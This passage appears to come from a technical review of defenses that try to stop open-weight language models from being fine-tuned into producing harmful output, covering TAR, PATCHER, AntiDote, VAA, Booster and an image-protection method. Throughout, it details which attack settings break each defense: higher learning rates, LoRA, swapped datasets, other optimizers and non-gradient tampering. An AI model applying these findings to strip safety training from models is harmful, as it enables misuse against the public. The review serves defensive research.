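The attack fully succeeded against Vaccine on Llama-2, making the model both more harmful and better at general questions. CTRAP is supposed to make the model collapse under attack, but on Zephyr the model lost only about seven points of general ability.

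VAA gives extra weight in safety training to the examples a model forgets most easily. On Qwen3 it worked in the sense that the attacked model ended up answering general questions with about chance accuracy. But harmfulness had peaked earlier in the run, and an attacker can stop at any point and keep the best version. That version's usefulness depends on how much general ability the model still had at the peak.

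Only VAA on Zephyr held, keeping harmfulness below 0.07 at all three learning rates, but the defended model started at 0.425 on general ability, compared with 0.664 for undefended Zephyr. Casper and colleagues had earlier found that defenses that survived repeated fine-tuning also tended to damage the model's knowledge and fluency. Zloczower and colleagues can't say whether VAA would have survived a longer attack, and nobody tuned the attack against it. VAA did much worse on the other models, so the protection it gave Zephyr doesn't seem to generalize.

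Most of the runs are weaker evidence about attack length than the paper's title suggests. In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, so the attacker usually didn't need the extra steps. If the defenses had mainly delayed the attack, harmfulness should have risen later than in the undefended model. The early measurements also can't show the delay precisely, because the learning rate was still rising during the first 337 steps.

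The study provides less evidence about defenses that simulate fine-tuning. It didn't test MLAC or TAR, and the two such defenses it did test, Booster and CTRAP, simulate only one step. TAR simulates 64 steps and could well hold for longer, as it did in its developers' 500-step tests. Zloczower and colleagues also adapted SAM-unlearning, originally a method for removing knowledge, to refusal, so its failure here doesn't test the original method. For four of the six defenses, they chose the settings partly by using the same multiple-choice questions they later used to measure general ability, which may inflate the defended models' starting scores.

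### Thousands of examples, hundreds of steps

Before either project appeared, Casper and colleagues had observed in a review, first posted in September 2025, that papers on new defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers test these defenses, the review notes, the best last for only several hundred steps. In a talk that November, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) gave a lower figure of a few dozen steps or perhaps a couple of hundred.

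The review gives the developers' figures in examples and the outsiders' in steps. *TamperBench*, which Casper co-wrote, gives both in steps, making the gap look larger than the review's wording supports. Each step uses a batch of examples, so an attack using 10,000 examples takes about 156 steps with TAR's batches of 64 and 1,250 steps with the batches of eight in Zloczower and colleagues' experiment. A developer's report that a defense resists 10,000 examples may therefore be consistent with an outsider's report of breaking it after 300 steps.

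The gap is real for TAR, because its developers and its attackers both measured attacks in fine-tuning steps, and the developers had to lower their claim from thousands of steps to hundreds. RepNoise is another clear case, since its protection disappeared when Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with only the order of the examples changed.

Which of two attacks is longer can depend on whether length is measured in steps or examples. The 500-step attacks in TAR's revised tests used 64 examples per step, or 32,000 in all, counting repeats. Zloczower and colleagues' attacks ran for nearly seven times as many steps but used only 27,000 examples. Neither unit accounts for the learning rate or the number of failed attempts. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computation and effort as competing measures, and none has become standard.

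Part of the gap probably arises before anyone designs a stronger attack, because some defenses are hard to reproduce. TamperBench found no benefit from RSN-Tune, either in its own implementation or with the developers' code. It found little effect from SDD until the learning rate was raised to 40 times the published value. Booster, however, easily passed its initial check, lowering the score after a LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03. That would have looked like a strong result if testing had stopped there.

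Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring harmfulness and general ability repeatedly during an attack, and running the same attack on an undefended model for comparison. This avoids much of the difficulty of choosing a unit for the attack's length, because if a defense delays the attack, harmfulness will rise later than in the undefended model in any unit. It doesn't replace a search over attack settings. They tried only three learning rates, and VAA on Zephyr, the one defense that survived their attack, hasn't yet been tested against an attacker who tunes the other settings.

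## Training against more varied attackers, 2024 to 2026

Defenses can fail against attackers their developers never simulated, so since 2024 developers have simulated a wider range. They have added new kinds of attacker, run longer simulated attacks, and trained a second network to do the attacking. Each change seems to have helped, including against some attackers outside the simulation. But the gains mostly shrink when an attacker changes a setting that the simulation kept fixed, and most of the evidence comes from the defenses' own developers.

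### One added attacker

The clearest experiment on adding a kind of attacker comes from Tamirisa and colleagues, who added one that switches datasets to TAR's simulation. They did this in response to a test attack that trains on forget-set text for 200 steps and then on harmless text for 300. The added attacker starts with harmless text and switches to the forget set at a random point, on average two thirds of the way through its 64 steps. Adding it lowered the average biology score from 58.7% to 29.7% for the two test attackers that switch datasets, and from 44.9% to 35.2% for all 26 test attackers.

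The effect on the other 24 follows from these averages:

(26 × 44.9 − 2 × 58.7) / 24 ≈ 43.8

(26 × 35.2 − 2 × 29.7) / 24 ≈ 35.7

The scores of these 24 attackers fell by about 8 points on average, although the developers had not added the new attacker to stop them. These 24 attackers accounted for 194 of the 252 points that all 26 lost in total.

Some of this spillover must have reached attacks that now fail completely. The eight attacks that still work against the finished model (LoRA, the lower learning rate, the SGDR schedule and Adadelta) score between 43% and 68%. Even if all eight had fully restored the knowledge before the change, they could account for only about 120 of the 194 points, so the rest must have come from the 16 attacks that now end near 25%. But the addition did not solve the problem of LoRA or small steps.

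One plausible explanation for the gain is that the two-stage attacker reaches the forget set from weights that have already moved. The defense then has to work over a wider area around the released weights, which would help against other attackers too. Tamirisa and colleagues did not test this explanation. The number of simulated attacks probably doesn't explain the gain. If both versions trained for 750 rounds, adding the new attacker at two learning rates cut the rounds for each of the original four from about 188 to 125.

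The experiment is weaker evidence than a test on new attackers would be, because the test attacks had helped guide the defense's design. The developers also seem to have trained only one model of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the change. A better experiment would leave one kind of attacker out of both the simulation and the design process, test the finished model on that kind alone, and repeat this for each kind. Qi and colleagues tested only TAR's released weights, so their results don't show how much the added attacker contributed.

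### Longer simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues also trained versions of TAR with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each for 1,000 steps. With each increase, the attacker's loss stayed high for longer and at a higher level. They report only loss curves for one attack, not WMDP scores, so it's unclear how much knowledge each version protected. But the trend agrees with MLAC's results, where 16 simulated steps worked better than four.

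Lengthening the simulated attacks adds far more training steps for the defender than lengthening a real attack adds for the attacker. TAR used 750 rounds of 64 simulated steps, or 48,000 in all, and the finished model reliably resisted attacks for about 500 steps, so each step of resistance took nearly 100 simulated ones. If resistance grew in proportion to the length of the simulated attacks, withstanding the 10,000-step attacks used in *Deep Ignorance* would take simulated attacks of 1,280 steps, or 960,000 steps in all, while an attacker needs only one successful run. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the defender has to commit to a defense before release and the attacker chooses the attack's length afterwards, so a defense can't depend on out-training the attacker.

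Image models allow a more controlled test of how the length of the simulated attack affects a safeguard. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) simulates a single fine-tuning step to stop a model from relearning copyrighted characters. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (October 2026) compares short simulations with much longer ones.

The paper is about protecting artists' pictures. Before publishing a picture, an artist can use a tool to add an almost invisible pattern. The researchers trained part of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to turn any picture with this pattern into a high-contrast design, so that nobody could use the model to edit it. The attacker fine-tunes the released model to treat protected pictures normally again.

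The short simulation runs three or five steps from the current weights. The long version adds a full pass through the 3,602 training pictures once per epoch, records how far the weights moved, and starts the short simulation from there. It does not differentiate through the long attack, which reduces the computation needed.

The researchers measured protection by how different an edit of a protected picture looked from the same edit of the unprotected picture. The original model scored 0.225 on this measure, and all the protected models started at about 0.75. After 20 epochs of attack, the model trained without a simulated attack scored 0.118, the model trained with a short simulation scored 0.107, and the model trained with a long simulation scored 0.622. The models trained with no simulation or a short one had lost their protection within one epoch. A second run with the long simulation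 ended at 0.495, so the benefit varied but was large in both runs.

The researchers also compared how the simulated and real attacks changed the weights. In the next table, 1 means the two changes point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. The last column shows how far the simulation moved the weights, as a percentage of the distance the real attack moved them in ten epochs.

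| Simulation | Direction, 2 epochs | Direction, 10 epochs | Direction, 50 epochs | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.249 | 0.165 | 0.049 | 2 |
| 5 steps | 0.252 | 0.168 | 0.051 | 4 |
| One epoch | 0.188 | 0.195 | 0.102 | 59 |

The longer simulation matches the later stages of the attack better. The agreement is far above chance for a space with 34 million dimensions, but it is low in absolute terms, since a value of 0.195 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees.

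How far a simulated attack moves the weights may matter more here than the direction it moves them. After two epochs, the short simulations matched the real attack's direction more closely, but the protection trained with them had already disappeared. These simulations had hardly moved the weights, so the defender had trained only against the very beginning of the attack.

Besides running a long simulation, the defender penalizes the attacked model for reconstructing a protected picture too accurately. Without that penalty, protection after 20 epochs was 0.161 instead of 0.622, even with the long simulation.

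The long pass took 6.5 of the 36 hours of training on one consumer graphics card, which is fairly little compute. The loss of image quality is more serious and affects everyone who uses the model. The model's reconstructions of ordinary pictures had about 2.6 times the squared error of the short version's. The researchers tested only one attack, at one learning rate, and did not tune it against the defense. They describe the result as a delay, not as security.

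### PATCHER: reusing a long attack

In June 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced PATCHER, which makes long simulated attacks affordable for language models by reusing each one many times. Its purpose is to keep a model refusing harmful requests. Training goes as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps.
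2. Subtract the model's weights θ from the copy's weights to get an attack vector δ.
3. Train the model on refusals for 1,000 steps, counting its loss both with and without δ added to the weights.
4. Return to step 1, for a total of 15 rounds.

In step 3, the defender minimizes

½ L(θ + δ) + ½ L(θ)

where L is the loss on refusals. The first term trains the model to refuse after an attack, and the second trains it to refuse at release. TAR also treats the attacker's change to the weights as fixed, but only for one update. PATCHER keeps using the same δ for 1,000 updates, even though θ changes in the meantime.

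PATCHER runs 15 attacks of 300 steps each, or 4,500 steps in total. Running a new attack for each of its 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million steps. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary refusal training and used about a quarter more memory. A parallel version took 1.55 times as long but used 2.6 times the memory.

PATCHER's developers also give a mathematical reason for simulating longer attacks. They compare the gradient the defender uses with the exact gradient for an attack of T_test steps. For a small learning rate η, the error relative to the exact gradient is at most about

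η [M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train)]

where T_train is the length of the simulated attack, M₋ and M₊ are upper limits on the curvature of the attacker's and defender's losses, and G limits how large the attacker's gradient can be relative to the defender's. Making the simulated attack as long as the real one removes the second term. The first term remains, because it comes from the first-order shortcut.

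That remaining term can be large. If η times M₋ is 0.001, the term equals 2 for a 2,000-step attack, so the error could be twice the size of the gradient. The proof also assumes that the simulated and real attackers use the same data and learning rate, so it gives no guarantee against attackers who change either.

### How much PATCHER's protection depends on the attacker

The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The standard attacker fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 school mathematics problems, at the same learning rate and batch size as the simulation. An AI judge, Qwen3-Max, then classified whether each answer to a harmful request fully complied. The average share of fully compliant answers across three sets of requests was 20.9% for PATCHER and 51.1% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

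The size of this advantage depends heavily on the judge. When the developers rescored the answers with four other AI judges, PATCHER still did best, but its lead over ordinary refusal training shrank from 30 points to between 3 and 6. A student's ratings of a sample of answers agreed reasonably well with Qwen3-Max's, which gives some support to the larger figure, but the defense needs further testing because the judges differ so much.

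PATCHER gave little protection when trained against simulated attacks of 50 steps. Protection improved quickly as the attacks grew to 300 steps, but longer attacks added less and less. The developers suggest that beyond some length, the difference between the simulated and real attackers' data matters more than the difference in attack length.

The table shows the results when the attacker changed other settings. The figures are the percentages of answers that Qwen3-Max judged fully harmful, averaged over the three sets of requests. Most of the tests with changed settings appear to be single runs.

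| Change to the attack | Ordinary refusal training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF | 55.6 | 34.6 |
| Harmful examples from Toxic-DPO | 57.5 | 48.1 |
| General instructions in place of mathematics | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Short warm-up | 38.9 | 23.9 |
| RMSProp optimizer | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| Learning rate doubled | 57.3 | 44.7 |
| Learning rate five times as high | 79.9 | 64.4 |
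| LoRA, learning rate five times as high | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| A loss that compares pairs of answers | 46.8 | 44.6 |

PATCHER's advantage dropped from 30 points to about 13 when the attacker doubled the learning rate, and to between 6 and 7 when the attacker used LoRA. New data also had a large effect, although it had made no difference to TAR's biology safeguard. The best attack made 64% of PATCHER's answers harmful and 80% of the ordinary model's. Against an attacker who tried every attack in the table, PATCHER's advantage would therefore be 16 points, about half as large as in the standard test.

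PATCHER's weakness to high learning rates is the opposite of TAR's weakness to low ones. This is probably because PATCHER trains the model to keep refusing at a certain distance from the released weights, rather than trying to make the attack fail, and an attacker who takes larger steps can move the weights beyond that distance. The developers acknowledge this and suggest adding simulated attackers with other learning rates and optimizers.

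PATCHER's protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. When the attacker trained for longer on the same examples, PATCHER kept roughly the same lead over other defenses. Its developers think that larger datasets produce more varied attacks, which are less likely to resemble the 15 in the simulation.

The training also made the model harder to jailbreak with prompts alone, although the simulation had included only changes to the weights. One automated method of finding jailbreak prompts succeeded 15% of the time against a model trained with PATCHER and 53.5% of the time against one given ordinary refusal training.

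PATCHER did not clearly reduce the model's general ability. After fine-tuning on general instructions mixed with harmful examples, the PATCHER model scored 41.9% on MMLU and the ordinary model scored 35.7%. But the developers made these comparisons after fine-tuning, so the results are weaker evidence about the model as released, and a model this small has little general knowledge to lose.

### AntiDote: learning to attack

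PATCHER and TAR both run their simulated attacks against the current weights, so the attacks change as the defense improves. But the attack recipes stay the same, so the simulated attacker cannot choose another learning rate if one stops working. MLAC's attacker could adjust its learning rate, and a defense from September 2025 lets its attacker adapt much more.

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) replaces the simulated fine-tuning run with a hypernetwork, a neural network that produces weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes in the language model's internal activations on a harmful request and produces a LoRA patch meant to make the model comply. Training alternates between teaching the hypernetwork to produce more damaging patches and teaching the language model to refuse with the patches applied. A separate loss, computed without any patch, protects the model's general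 ability.

Producing a patch takes one pass through the hypernetwork, whereas an attack in TAR takes 64 training steps. The defender can also differentiate through the whole calculation, so it doesn't need the first-order shortcut. This gives an accurate gradient for defending against the patches, but it doesn't make the patches accurate imitations of fine-tuning. The hypernetwork can produce a different patch for each request, whereas a real attacker uses one fine-tuned model for all of them. But it doesn't build a patch over hundreds of successive steps, as fine-tuning can.

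Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on data that was 20% harmful. On average, AntiDote left 7.4% of the answers harmful, compared with 38.6% for ordinary fine-tuning without a defense and 29.0% for TAR. Accuracy on the benign tasks was about a point higher with AntiDote than with ordinary fine-tuning. On a 12-billion-parameter model, AntiDote needed somewhat less memory than Booster and took nearly the same time.

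These figures don't show that a defense will survive a determined attacker, because Booster did almost as well in the same test. It averaged 9.6%, about two points worse than AntiDote, and beat AntiDote on one of the ten models. Yet Booster simulates only one small step, and it failed badly when the TamperBench team tuned it against a weakened attacker and then used a strong one.

Sanyal and colleagues also tested AntiDote against 52 other attacks, including jailbreak prompts and direct changes to the weights. It did best overall, but Booster and TAR were slightly better against prompts that hid a harmful request among harmless instructions. The researchers suggest that such prompts make the model's activations look normal, so the hypernetwork has not prepared the model for them. A learned attacker therefore also fails to cover some attacks, and which ones it misses depends on what it can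 observe and what kinds of change it can produce.

AntiDote's restriction to LoRA patches may be the most important of these limits. TAR simulated full fine-tuning and was weak against LoRA, and AntiDote could have the reverse problem and be weak against full fine-tuning. PATCHER's developers list AntiDote among the defenses designed mainly for small, constrained changes to the weights, but neither they nor Zloczower and colleagues tested it.

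Comparisons with TAR in these papers are hard to trust. TAR clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning in Sanyal and colleagues' tests, but in PATCHER's main test, 88% of TAR's answers were harmful, compared with 51% for ordinary refusal training. The PATCHER team trained its own version of TAR with much smaller batches than the original, which may not have suited it. Beating one version of TAR is therefore weak evidence that a new defense would beat TAR at its best.

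### Number, variety, length and adaptation

The experiments change different parts of the simulation, but there is little direct evidence on simply running more attacks of the same kind. The best comes from PATCHER, where harmful answers fell from 20.9% when the attack vector was replaced every 1,000 updates to 14.1% at every 500 and 13.1% at every 200. If the total number of updates stayed the same, these intervals gave 15, 30 and 75 attacks respectively. But replacing the vectors more often also kept them more up to date, so the number of attacks may not explain the drop.

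| Change | Gain against attackers not simulated | Extra computation | General ability | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attacks (PATCHER) | Harmful answers fell from 20.9% to 13.1% | Up to five times as many attack steps | Not reported for this comparison | Developers |
| Another kind of attacker (TAR) | Average biology score of 24 other attackers fell by 8 points | Little, if the number of rounds stayed the same | Not reported for this comparison | Developers; outsiders tested only the finished model |
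| Longer attacks (TAR) | Attacker's loss stayed high for longer | In proportion to the length | Not reported for this comparison | Developers; outsiders tested only the finished model |
| Longer attacks (image protection) | Protection score after attack rose from 0.107 to 0.622 | About a fifth more training time | Clearly worse image quality | Developers |
| Learned attacker (AntiDote) | Harmful answers fell from 38.6% to 7.4%, compared with no defense | Similar to Booster | About the same after fine-tuning | Developers |

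The gains in the table are not comparable because the models, attacks and measures differ. AntiDote's figure is also for the whole method, whereas the others come from changing part of a defense. Measuring what a learned attacker adds would require training the same defense against fixed LoRA patches.

Training against more kinds of attacker has the best evidence of improving protection against other kinds, while training against longer attacks seems to help mainly against long attacks. For example, PATCHER's simulated attacks were nearly five times as long as TAR's, but they all used the same dataset, optimizer and learning rate, and its protection was weaker against attacks that changed any of these.

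### What sampling can't cover

A defender could combine these methods and draw long attacks from a wide range of settings, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Only seven settings produced the 36,000 runs calculated earlier. A simulation can also easily skip some of the attacks prepared for it. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* prepared 36 configurations and used one per epoch in a fixed order. Training lasted 20 epochs, so 16 configurations were never used, including all those in which the attacker changed both parts of the model that the defense had altered.

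Drawing configurations at random avoids that problem, and the defender doesn't need to try every combination. Suppose the defender draws 750 attackers from the earlier list, which has six learning rates and a choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA with a particular learning rate would come up about 62 times, and LoRA with a particular learning rate, schedule and optimizer would come up about four times. With only 15 attacks, as in PATCHER, the second combination would have about an 8% chance of appearing. Random sampling therefore covers simple combinations well if the defender can run hundreds of attacks, but it never covers a setting missing from the list.

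Rare attackers can still succeed even when training includes them. Averages misled readers of TAR's test results, and they can cause a similar problem in training, which minimizes an average over the simulated attackers. Training may leave a model open to one rare but very successful attack if blocking it would make many common attacks slightly more successful.

Giving the rare attacker more weight would help, but the defender has to know which attacker needs it. The defender could find out by running every attacker on the list in each round and training against the most successful one. With 50 recipes and TAR's 750 rounds, that would take 37,500 simulated attacks. Reusing attack vectors, as PATCHER does, would reduce this to 50 attacks in each of 15 rounds, or 750 in all, the same number as in TAR. Each attack would be longer, but a large developer would still have enough compute to run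 them all. None of the defenses described here uses this method.

Even sampling attackers more widely might not produce a good defense. If a model's defense relies on sharp curvature, it may be impossible to block attacks at every learning rate without ruining the model. Wider sampling would then reveal the conflict between blocking attacks and keeping the model usable, but wouldn't resolve it. Removing the harmful knowledge, as *Deep Ignorance* tried to do by filtering the training data, depends less on listing the right attackers.

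Some attackers don't fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) reports that tampering without gradient training also weakened TAR. Simulating more fine-tuning runs, even varied ones, would not necessarily protect against such tampering.
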